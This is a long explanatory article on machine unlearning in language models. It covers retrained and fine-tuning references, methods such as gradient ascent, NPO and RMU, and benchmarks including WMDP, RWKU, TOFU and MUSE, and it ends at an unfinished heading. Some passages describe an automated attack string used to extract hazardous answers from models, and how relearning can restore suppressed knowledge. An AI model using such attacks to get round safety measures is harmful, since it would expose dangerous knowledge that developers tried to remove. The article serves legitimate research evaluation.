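# Retraining from scratch as the reference for language model unlearning, and whether models trained on filtered data can replace it

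## What is machine unlearning, and why is a retrained model its standard?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some of the training data from a machine-learning model that has already been trained. A developer might use it when a patient withdraws from a medical study whose records were used to train a diagnostic model, when a publisher objects to the use of its books, or when a language model turns out to be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In the original form of the problem, unlearning succeeds if the changed model resembles the one that the same training procedure would have produced without the unwanted data. That model, trained from scratch on everything else, is the *retrained reference*.

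Large language models rarely have a retrained model to serve as a reference, because retraining costs too much and nobody can list all the text from which the model learned, say, virology. A possible substitute is a *filtered model*, which is pretrained from scratch on a corpus filtered by a classifier or word list to remove a subject. Whether it can replace a retrained model depends on the purpose of the reference, which researchers established using models far smaller than today's.

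### Training, forget set and retain set

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.7 to that average, and a probability of 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that lower the loss. *Pretraining* starts from random weights, trains on an enormous body of text, and uses most of the computing. *Fine-tuning* then continues training on a smaller set, such as questions paired with good answers.

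The *forget set* is the group of training examples whose influence unlearning should remove. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, or a sample of it that researchers use to check that the model keeps its other abilities.

Each training step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier steps. Every update after an example therefore depends implicitly on that example, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*. This means that no one can look up the example's separate effect on the weights and subtract it.

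### From deletion requests to a definition

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. One of their reasons for proposing it was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October 2014. Another reason was security, since an attacker can slip false examples into a malware detector's training data, and the detector stays compromised until their effect is removed. The General Data Protection Regulation has since made erasure a general right in European law. Its *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* obliges whoever controls personal data to erase it "without undue delay" on certain grounds.

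Deleting a record from a database may keep it out of future models, but it doesn't change existing ones, as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) observe in *Descent-to-Delete*. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) describe facing this problem in *Making AI Forget You*. One of them had received an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, saying that some participants had withdrawn. Thousands of classifiers had already learned from those records.

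Cao and Yang's own method works for algorithms that use the training data only through a few sums. A simple spam filter, for example, may need only counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To unlearn one message, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the probabilities. For one malware detector this took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. Cao and Yang measured how complete the unlearning was by counting the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one gave the same prediction. The score ignored whether predictions were correct, so an error that both systems made counted as agreement. The later standard also mostly judges unlearning by how closely the result matches a retrained model.

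Their measure had a gap, though. If training involves chance, retraining twice gives two different systems, and Cao and Yang accepted agreement with any one of them. Ginart and colleagues closed the gap with the first definition suited to randomized training. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure, which receives the trained model A(D) along with F and D. *Exact unlearning* means that, for every set R of possible models,

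Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R].

This condition means that unlearning is exactly as likely to produce a model with any given property as retraining without the forget set F. Ginart and colleagues stated it for a single data point, and later papers apply it to a whole set. Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the condition, so anyone with unlimited computing could simply retrain. Ginart and colleagues therefore regard deletion as only a computational problem.

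*Approximate unlearning* loosens the equality. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, and Neel and colleagues after them, borrowed the form of the relaxation from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output may reveal about one person's record. An unlearning procedure meets the (ε, δ) condition if, for every R,

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ, and

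Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ.

Suppose R is the set of all models that answer some question correctly. The probability that unlearning produces a model in R can be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same bound applies with unlearning and retraining swapped. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition is exact unlearning. Other measures of distance are possible, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) allows closeness in behaviour as well as in weights, provided the comparison is always with retraining without F.

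Requiring only that the unlearned weights lie near the retrained ones is not enough, because nearby weights can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy case. Suppose each training example has a feature of its own, and a linear model that starts at zero puts weight on a feature only if the matching example was in the data. Retraining without the example leaves that weight at exactly zero. If an approximate method leaves it at 0.001, the model is very near the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was there. To prevent this, they add enough random noise during training to hide such differences.

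Guo and colleagues' proof covers linear classifiers, and Neel and colleagues' covers convex losses, where the error surface has a single valley. With a convex loss, a few training steps on the reduced data bring the old model within a provable distance of the new optimum, and added noise masks the remaining difference. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the definition still sets a target, but there is no usable proof that any method that takes less compute than retraining meets it.

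### Why the comparison is between distributions

Training a neural network involves randomness in the starting weights, the order of the examples, and sometimes the timing of parallel processors. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices under the programmer's control. Two models retrained on the same reduced data with different seeds will have different weights and will disagree on some questions, even though neither was trained on the forget set.

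So the target is a distribution of models, and any one retrained model is a single sample from it. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that neither different nor identical weights show whether two models had the same training data. Experimenters therefore need to compare the gap between an unlearned model and a retrained one with the gap between two retrained models. If retrained models differ among themselves by three points on a test, a two-point gap between one of them and an unlearned model is not evidence that unlearning failed.

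### What the model should still get right

People often expect an unlearned model to fail on everything in the forget set. The definition implies something else, and a score from a neighbouring field makes the difference easy to compute. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, wanted to explain why accurate classifiers fit even odd and mislabelled examples, and for that purpose defined how far a training procedure memorizes an item i:

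mem(i) = Pr[A(D) is right on i] − Pr[A(D∖{i}) is right on i].

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose that models trained with the item answer it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it 60% of the time. The memorization score is the difference, 0.35. Models trained without the item still reach 60% because they can work out the answer from related examples or have a fair chance of guessing it. Unlearning should therefore bring accuracy on this item down to 60%. A method that lowers it to zero removes too much and leaves a model that retraining would hardly ever produce.

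For some items, the target accuracy is close to zero. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model gives that answer only if it trained on that picture, so the score is near one and retraining without the picture removes the answer. A well-known fact that appears throughout the corpus has a score near zero, so unlearning has almost nothing to change. No single level of accuracy on the forget set can count as success for both items, and setting the right level for each requires a retrained reference or a good estimate of one.

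Estimating it takes many models, because a single retrained model with a fixed way of answering gets the item either right or wrong. Ten retrainings would estimate the 60% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a hundred would reduce that to about 5. Computing such scores directly, by removing one example at a time, is infeasible for a large dataset, so *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates a closely related quantity from models trained on random subsamples of the data.

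*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two near-identical examples will both get low memorization scores even if the model has memorized them, because removing one leaves the other in the data. Similarly, a reference model retrained without one copy of a web page is still trained on the other copies. This is part of a larger question about whether the reference model's training data should exclude only the listed documents or everything on their subject.

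### Making real retraining cheaper

SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated training), a method by Bourtoule and colleagues, still removes data by retraining but needs less computation because the provider prepares before any deletion requests arrive. The provider splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between models. Each shard is divided into slices, and the provider saves a copy of the model's weights before adding each new slice. To make a prediction, the provider combines the models' outputs by vote. When someone requests a deletion, the provider finds the shard that holds the example, returns to the weights saved before its slice was added, and retrains that model from there without the example, so the example has had no influence on any model in the new ensemble.

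With 20 shards of 50 slices each, their formula gives a best case of 510 times less retraining for a single request. The gain shrinks quickly when several requests are handled together, because they affect several shards. On Purchase, a set of shopping records, eight requests went 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, 18 requests went 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. The results were much worse on ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object. There, 39 requests went 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses dropped by 19.45 points, because each small model was trained on too few pictures of each kind. Starting from a pretrained network cut the loss to about two points, but deletion then reaches only the later stage of training.

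SISA is exact relative to its own way of training, so its proper reference is a retrained ensemble of small models. It doesn't help a company that wants one large model. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) applied the method to text models, but splitting the pretraining of a large language model into isolated pieces would lose much of the benefit of scale.

Retraining is practical in small experiments. A classifier for small images trains quickly on ordinary hardware, so early unlearning papers could train the reference model and report its results beside those of their own method. Some recent papers still work at that scale. In *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), the baseline for removing a whole class of images is a network retrained without that class. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026)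 use retrained models as training data, which is feasible only because each retraining takes very little compute. They repeatedly sample a small dataset, train a classifier on it with and without some of the examples, and fit a second network to predict the retrained weights from the original ones.

### Changing the finished model instead

Most unlearning methods for language models work *post hoc*, altering the finished model's weights with a short further round of training. Four of these methods recur in the comparisons with retrained and filtered models. None of the four includes a retrained model in its loss, so only experiments can show whether the resulting model resembles one.

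*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it, so the model gives those texts lower and lower probability. Because the loss has no upper limit, it can keep rising long after the texts have become improbable, and this can ruin the model's general ability to produce language. Researchers call this failure catastrophic collapse. A common precaution is to train on the retain set at the same time.

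*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced, puts a brake on that push. It adapts a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half, with the forget texts in that role. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting that the experimenter chooses. Differentiating shows that each text pushes with a strength of 2r^β / (1 + r^β) relative to gradient ascent. At the start r is 1 and so is the strength. With β at 0.9, the value in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a text that has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability pushes with about 3% of its first strength. As β approaches zero the brake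 disappears and gradient ascent returns. (Papers on NPO call the original model the "reference model". It is the model before unlearning, and has nothing to do with the retrained reference.)

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from a text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented it together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber hazards. RMU picks one random direction at the start, then trains a few layers to move the activations on forget texts towards a large vector in that direction. Later layers then receive noise instead of usable information about, for example, a virus. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse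 Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU typically lowers scores on WMDP's biology questions without greatly lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

*Circuit breaking*, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closely related to RMU, but it was designed to stop harmful outputs and does not claim to delete data. Like RMU, it has a loss term that keeps activations on harmless texts close to their original values. On harmful texts, it penalizes any similarity in direction between the new activations and the original ones until the two are at right angles, whereas RMU pushes activations toward a fixed random target. Yoon and colleagues classify both methods as obfuscation of internal representations, and gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of likelihood. They would not call either group "unlearning". This is a dispute over labels, but they are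 right that a model with scrambled activations differs from one that never learned the subject.

### Two ways to look for what remains

A *relearning test* fine-tunes the unlearned model on the removed subject and measures how fast the knowledge returns. If a few examples bring back facts that they don't contain, those facts were probably still in the weights. Speed alone is hard to interpret, because any capable model learns from fine-tuning, even one never trained on the subject. The useful measure is therefore how much faster the unlearned model learns the subject than a retrained model does under the same fine-tuning.

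*Membership inference* means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models tend to give lower loss to texts they trained on, so the simplest test sets a loss threshold and counts every text below it as a member. In the formal definition, let R be the set of models for which a tester would say "this text was in the training data". If unlearning meets the condition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models can flag at most about 5.5% of unlearned ones. The guarantee covers a tester who sees only the model after unlearning. Someone who has kept a copy of the earlier model can compare the two, and Neel and colleagues cite attacks on SISA that exploit this. If unlearning raises a text's loss far above that of comparable unseen texts, the high loss also suggests that somebody tried to remove it.

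## Why do language model papers rarely have a retrained model to compare with?

Relearning tests and membership inference both need a retrained model as a reference for interpreting their results, yet papers on language models usually dismiss retraining in a sentence. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built an unlearning benchmark called BLUR, mention three obstacles: retraining is expensive, the original training data may be unavailable, and researchers may be unable to trace a model's behaviour to particular documents. A fourth obstacle is that many unlearning requests name a subject or a behaviour but don't identify any data to remove. More funding would fully remove only the first of these obstacles.

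### What more money would and would not buy

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call retraining billion-parameter models on revised corpora "computationally infeasible". This is true for most university groups. A company that has pretrained a model once could do so again, though hardly for every deletion request. Research needs fewer runs, since one retrained model serves every unlearning method tested on the same forget set. The number of runs grows only with the number of forget sets and seeds, so three forget sets with three seeds each take nine pretraining runs, however many methods the study compares.

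Retraining also requires the corpus. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, note that the pretraining corpora of most open-source language models are inaccessible, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add that outside auditors can't see proprietary datasets. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the training corpus as unknown and the forget set as "latent" in its notation, and bases all evaluation on a pool of held-out examples. A well-funded group can pretrain a new model on a public corpus and then retrain it without the forget set, but that produces a reference only for the new model. Only the developer could supply a reference for an existing model with a secret corpus.

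Even a developer with the corpus and the budget has to decide which documents to leave out. If the request concerns one record, the developer has to search for copies of it. If it concerns a fact, many documents may have contributed, and Jin and colleagues compare finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed.

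WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, shows how hard it is to find every document that would have to be removed before retraining. Li and colleagues assembled its biology forget set from PubMed papers that the question writers had used, and its cybersecurity forget set by crawling GitHub for passages on the questions' topics. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that nobody had fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, the usual test model, on these texts, so its knowledge comes from its general training, including pretraining. The pretraining corpus probably also contained textbooks and web pages with the same facts, so removing only the listed papers before retraining might change the score very little. Spending more on better classifiers and more human reviewers reduces the number of missed documents, but it can't show that the search is complete.

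Other targets can't be matched to a list of documents until someone makes a policy decision about what they cover. Yoon and colleagues give the example of forgetting how to help with bomb-making, which could mean only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry. Similarly, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Hu and colleagues ask whether a question about Botox for migraines belongs with the knowledge to keep or, because botulinum toxin can be a weapon, with the knowledge to remove. A larger budget doesn't answer these questions, and after someone has answered them, the developer still has to find the documents.

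A common workaround is to use examples of the unwanted behaviour as the forget set. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) does this with harmful question-and-answer pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. But if the model never trained on those pairs, they aren't a forget set in the original sense, and retraining without them would change nothing.

### What WMDP and RWKU measure instead

Li and colleagues say the goal on WMDP is to reduce a model's accuracy on its questions while maintaining performance on other benchmarks. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. The first release had 4,157 questions. The current version has 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives 408 for chemistry.

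The first version of the WMDP paper tested CUT, a forerunner of RMU, which lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues compare these figures with the original model and with three other unlearning methods. They have no model trained without the hazardous texts, so we can't tell whether such a model would score higher than 29.3% on biology, lower or about the same.

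It is also unclear how much related knowledge the model should lose. CUT greatly lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, and Li and colleagues conclude that it removed too much. They may be right, but a model pretrained without the dangerous virology papers might also know less introductory virology, and without a retrained model to compare with, nobody knows how much less.

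Li and colleagues also tried to break the unlearned model with an automated attack, which searches for a string of characters that will make a model answer. On the two prompts they used, the attack got answers from the original Yi-34B, a larger model, within 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They take this as a sign of resilience, and it is one for preventing misuse. But it counts against the method as unlearning in the original sense, because a model pretrained on everything except some virology and hacking would still write sentences.

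RWKU, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, uses 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, as unlearning targets and provides neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus. For methods that need a forget set, the experimenter has the original model write texts about the person and trains on those. The benchmark then tests the unlearned model with 13,131 probes, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial versions that use role play or another language. The score, where lower is better, is ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model produces in the right order.

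One of the baselines shows that this score has little to do with training data. Jin and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to behave as if it had forgotten the person, without changing its weights. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 1.9, while gradient ascent and NPO, which do change the weights, lowered it to 31.6 and 21.0 at best. On the smaller Phi-3, the same instruction lowered the score only from 47.4 to 34.6, so success depended on how well the model followed instructions.

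RWKU's membership test also treats a higher loss on texts about the target person as better, even when the loss is extreme. When Jin and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Wikipedia descriptions of the targets, the average score on this test rose from 226.7 to 1,640.9, and the score on unrelated texts more than tripled. A model that had never read about a target such as Stephen King would be unlikely to show a sevenfold rise.

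Probably no retrained model would behave as RWKU requires. After unlearning King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. Many pages about the film mention both people. A model retrained without any of these pages might be unable to name the actor, while one retrained on some of them could probably still name the author.

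### How a model that answers nothing can get a perfect score

Suppose the forget set is every article about an obscure Hungarian novelist, and the test has 100 questions about her. A model retrained without the articles has no training data about her, but it guesses from her name that she wrote in Hungarian, and gets 20 questions right through guesses like this. A second model answers "I don't know" to everything, and a third outputs random characters. If the forgetting score is the share of questions a model fails, the second and third models score 100%, while the retrained model scores only 80%, even though it is the standard for successful unlearning.

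Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. A model with scrambled activations picks letters at random and scores 25%. If a retrained model can use general biology to rule out one wrong option on each question, it scores about 33%, and the scrambled model again appears to have forgotten more than the retrained one.

On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, a retrained model's leakage rate can be well above zero. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on all the authors leaked information in answer to 98.25% of direct questions about those in the forget set. A version trained without the forget set still had a "leakage" rate of 23.75%, so an unlearning method that reached zero would be almost 24 points away from the reference.

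A score based on whether the model fails on the data it should forget can also miss influence that remains. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to unlearn it. The model would pass if it refused every question in that dataset, but it may still be better at mathematics in general because of the data. A retrained model would lack that improvement.

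There is still a reasonable case for these scores. A developer worried that users will obtain instructions for a weapon wants the model to fail to answer, and even a retrained model would be too capable if it could work out the instructions. Yoon and colleagues accept this aim as legitimate, but they ask researchers who can't retrain to either name and justify a substitute reference or claim only that the model doesn't disclose the material.

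Qiu and colleagues say the retrained model "cannot serve as a direct reference" for language models, so they restate the goal as a model that no longer memorizes the forget set and preserves everything else. Researchers can test this without retraining, but in practice the test often becomes "the lower the score, the better", which a model can satisfy by refusing to answer or producing noise.

### How common the practice is

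The best count of how these papers evaluate their methods comes from *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 72 papers from that year in a public list of work on language model unlearning. Of these, 82% used one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should retain. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Some papers relied only on WMDP, although its creators had warned that this "may yield a false sense of model safety". The 82% includes papers that used TOFU, which provides a retrained model for comparison, so it can't be read as the share of papers without one.

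The evidence on current practice comes from a handful of papers, not a systematic count. Six papers from 2026 that test on WMDP all measure forgetting by accuracy on its questions: *Forget What Comes Next*, *Distinguishable Deletion*, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, *EvoMU* and *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. *EvoMU* reports one minus the accuracy on biology, so a higher number means stronger suppression. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* and the mode connectivity paper do compare with a model trained without the forget set on TOFU, where the benchmark supplies one, but not on WMDP.

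On another set of tasks, the mode connectivity paper measures how closely a model's predictions on the forget set resemble those of a random model. A random model is the wrong reference for unlearning, because a retrained model has learned from the retain set.

Papers don't always use the reference model that a benchmark provides. Yoon and colleagues found several later papers that reuse TOFU's data but drop its reference model and judge forgetting by whether the model fails to reproduce the answers. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) is a recent example. Its "forget efficacy" score combines five quantities, none of which involves a model trained without the forget set. The score rises when the output overlaps less with the correct answer, when the model gives that answer a lower probability, and when its choice of next token is more uncertain.

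Leaving out the comparison with a reference model can change which method ranks higher. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU that included GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. GradDiff strongly suppressed the answers but moved away from the reference model, which lowered its privacy score. Leaving privacy out of the overall ranking reversed the order in GradDiff's favour.

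Some papers that report a result for "retraining" repeat only the fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls its retrained model the "golden standard", and *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) reports "exact retraining" for models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Both start from an existing pretrained model and fine-tune it again without the forget set, which in *Deletion You Can Check* takes 150 training steps on 800 records. The resulting models keep whatever the base model learned in pretraining, so they are references for fine-tuning only.

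## What can be learned from benchmarks that repeat only the fine-tuning stage?

A *fine-tuning reference* is trained from the same pretrained model as the original, but its fine-tuning data leaves out the forget set. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining, so benchmarks can supply one. It works only if the model learned nothing about the forget set during pretraining. Benchmark builders therefore use material that can't have been in the pretraining data, such as facts about invented people or news published after the model's release. Comparisons with these references show that unlearning methods with good forgetting scores often produce models quite unlike the reference.

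### How TOFU builds and uses its reference

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. At first they used a generic prompt, and GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". For the final version, the researchers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took words for the titles from real books. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

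They then fine-tune a pretrained model, such as Llama-2-7B, for five passes over all 4,000 pairs. This raises its ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, from 36% to 98%. The score is as high as 36% before fine-tuning partly because the answers repeat words from the questions. The reference is a second copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned in the same way but without the forget set. The unlearning method changes the first copy, and the benchmark tests whether the result behaves like the second.

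The test uses a quantity called the *truth ratio*. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. The ratio is

R = [average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] ÷ P(paraphrase | question)^(1/length),

where length is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't look improbable merely because they are long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the original wording alone. Suppose a model gives 0.6 per token to the statement that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, and an average of 0.3 to versions that name romance or another wrong genre. The truth ratio is then 0.5. A model that has no idea what she writes would have a ratio nearer 1.

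The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' lists of truth ratios, which contain one ratio per forget-set question. For each value x, the test computes the share of each model's ratios that are at or below x. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares across all values of x.

Here is a small example with five questions. The reference has ratios of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the unlearned model has 0.4, 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 and 1.05. At x = 0.5, the shares are 0 for the reference and 2/5 for the unlearned model. No other x gives a larger difference, so D is 0.4. When both lists have n entries, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out to

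p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²).

With n = 5, the p-value is about 0.90. If both lists came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would occur about 90% of the time, so the test doesn't detect a difference. Maini and colleagues call this p-value *forget quality*, and higher is better.

However, the p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. A D of 0.4 gives a p-value of about 0.003 for 40 questions and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 200. In the paper's own check of the original model before any unlearning, forget quality was 0.0005 on the 40-question set and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the 200-question set. By the formula, these values correspond to a D of about 0.45 and 0.41, respectively. The original model was therefore slightly closer to its reference on the larger set, even though its forget quality there was a hundred billion times lower.

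*Negative Preference Optimization* treats any forget quality above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, and Maini and colleagues compare their results with the same threshold. A model can pass with a D of 0.30 on 40 questions, but needs a D below 0.10 on 400. A high p-value only means that the test failed to detect a difference, which is more likely when the forget set is small. Papers could avoid this problem by reporting D alongside the D between two reference models trained with different seeds.

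Another of the paper's checks shows that a model can know nothing about the invented authors and still not match the reference. Maini and colleagues tested a pretrained Llama that had never trained on TOFU. Its forget quality against the three references was 0.003, 0.03 and 0.17, so it failed against two of them at the usual threshold. The references have probably learned what a TOFU answer looks like by training on the other invented authors, and an unlearned model should keep that knowledge too.

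None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the 40-question set. Some did on the larger sets, but those models had become unusable and often produced repeated words. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model producing gibberish could score high on forget quality by giving right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, so they always report forget quality together with a measure of general ability.

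Researchers still use this test in late 2026. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) applies it to all the deleted authors at once after a series of deletion requests, so a model's score drops if an early deletion is reversed. *TULIP* (2026) uses a reference on TOFU, but on WMDP, where no reference exists, its only criterion is accuracy near 25%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PEBench*, applied the design to images of 200 invented people, using a model fine-tuned on the retain set as the "upper bound".

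### MUSE uses its reference for one score and not for others

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses longer, real texts, while TOFU's are short and synthetic. One forget set consists of BBC articles published after the release of the base model, Llama-2 7B. The other is the Harry Potter novels. Its base model wasn't pretrained on the books, and its retain set consists of fan wiki pages. As in TOFU, the reference is the base model fine-tuned on the retain set only.

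The privacy score makes proper use of this reference. It starts from a membership inference test and computes an AUC, which here is the chance that a random forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a random text it never trained on. For a model without the forget set the AUC should be near 0.5, and the news reference has 0.47. For the original model it is close to zero, because the forget-set texts nearly always look more familiar. The score is

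PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) ÷ AUC of reference,

and Lee and colleagues count values between −5% and 5% as success. A large negative value means that the texts still look familiar, and a large positive value means that they look suspiciously unfamiliar. Both count as failures.

The two memorization scores have no such target. One measures how closely the model continues a forget-set text from its opening words, and the other how well it answers questions about the texts. Lower is simply better. These are some of the results on news:

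| Model | Continues the text | Answers on forget set | PrivLeak (%) | Answers on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues count the zeros for gradient ascent and NPO as successes on both memorization scores, although the reference gets 20.8 and 33.1. On the questions, a score of zero is 33 points from the reference and the original model is 31 points away, so by that measure gradient ascent did slightly worse than leaving the model alone. These models also score zero on the retain set, which shows that they have stopped giving useful answers to anything. Gradient ascent with retain-set training came within about two points of the reference on the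 forget-set questions, but its privacy score was among the worst in the comparison, so agreement with the reference on one measure is weak evidence of agreement on another.

The Harry Potter results show how much a reference depends on its retain set. The reference scores 28.9 on questions about the novels, and some of that may come from the fan wiki pages in the retain set, which describe the same plots. On questions about the wiki pages, it scores 74.5 and the original model scores 66.9, so an unlearned model that matched the original would score below the reference.

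### Testing the metrics themselves

When a paper has no reference model, its metric should at least distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that doesn't. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve metrics this way in *OpenUnlearning*, using a Llama model with a billion parameters. They trained 30 models on the facts about TOFU's forget-set authors, in formats such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 models on similar material without those facts. They scored each metric by how often it ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

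The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95. Membership inference tests mostly scored around 0.93, word overlap with the correct answer 0.79, and the probability of a paraphrased answer 0.71. Dorna and colleagues then checked whether each metric's result still holds after storing the weights at lower precision or retraining on the forget set. The truth ratio scored 0.92 out of 1 for lower precision but only 0.43 for retraining. The best metric overall was *extraction strength*, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest.

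These results support the truth ratio as a detector of knowledge, but they don't validate forget quality, which adds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and was not among the twelve metrics. The separation also comes from models that had either trained on the facts or never seen them. In an unlearned model, the knowledge can instead be present but suppressed, and the poor results under retraining suggest that the metrics are weakest in this case.

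Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods by combining scores for forgetting, privacy and general ability. The reference got only 0.31 for forgetting, with 1.00 for privacy and 0.99 for ability. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with retain-set training, got 0.97 for forgetting and 0.003 for privacy, which they rightly describe as forgetting too much. But the combined score still rises with more forgetting, without limit, so the reference gets 0.58 overall. A method with 0.6 for forgetting, 0.9 for privacy and 0.95 for ability would get about 0.78 and beat the model it is supposed to imitate. The top method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, ranked first with 0.53 partly because its forgetting score of 0.32 was close to the reference's.

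A reference is also of limited help in choosing settings. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning runs but didn't use the privacy scores for tuning, because a developer who needs unlearning won't have a reference to tune against. The ranking could change considerably depending on which model they selected during tuning.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

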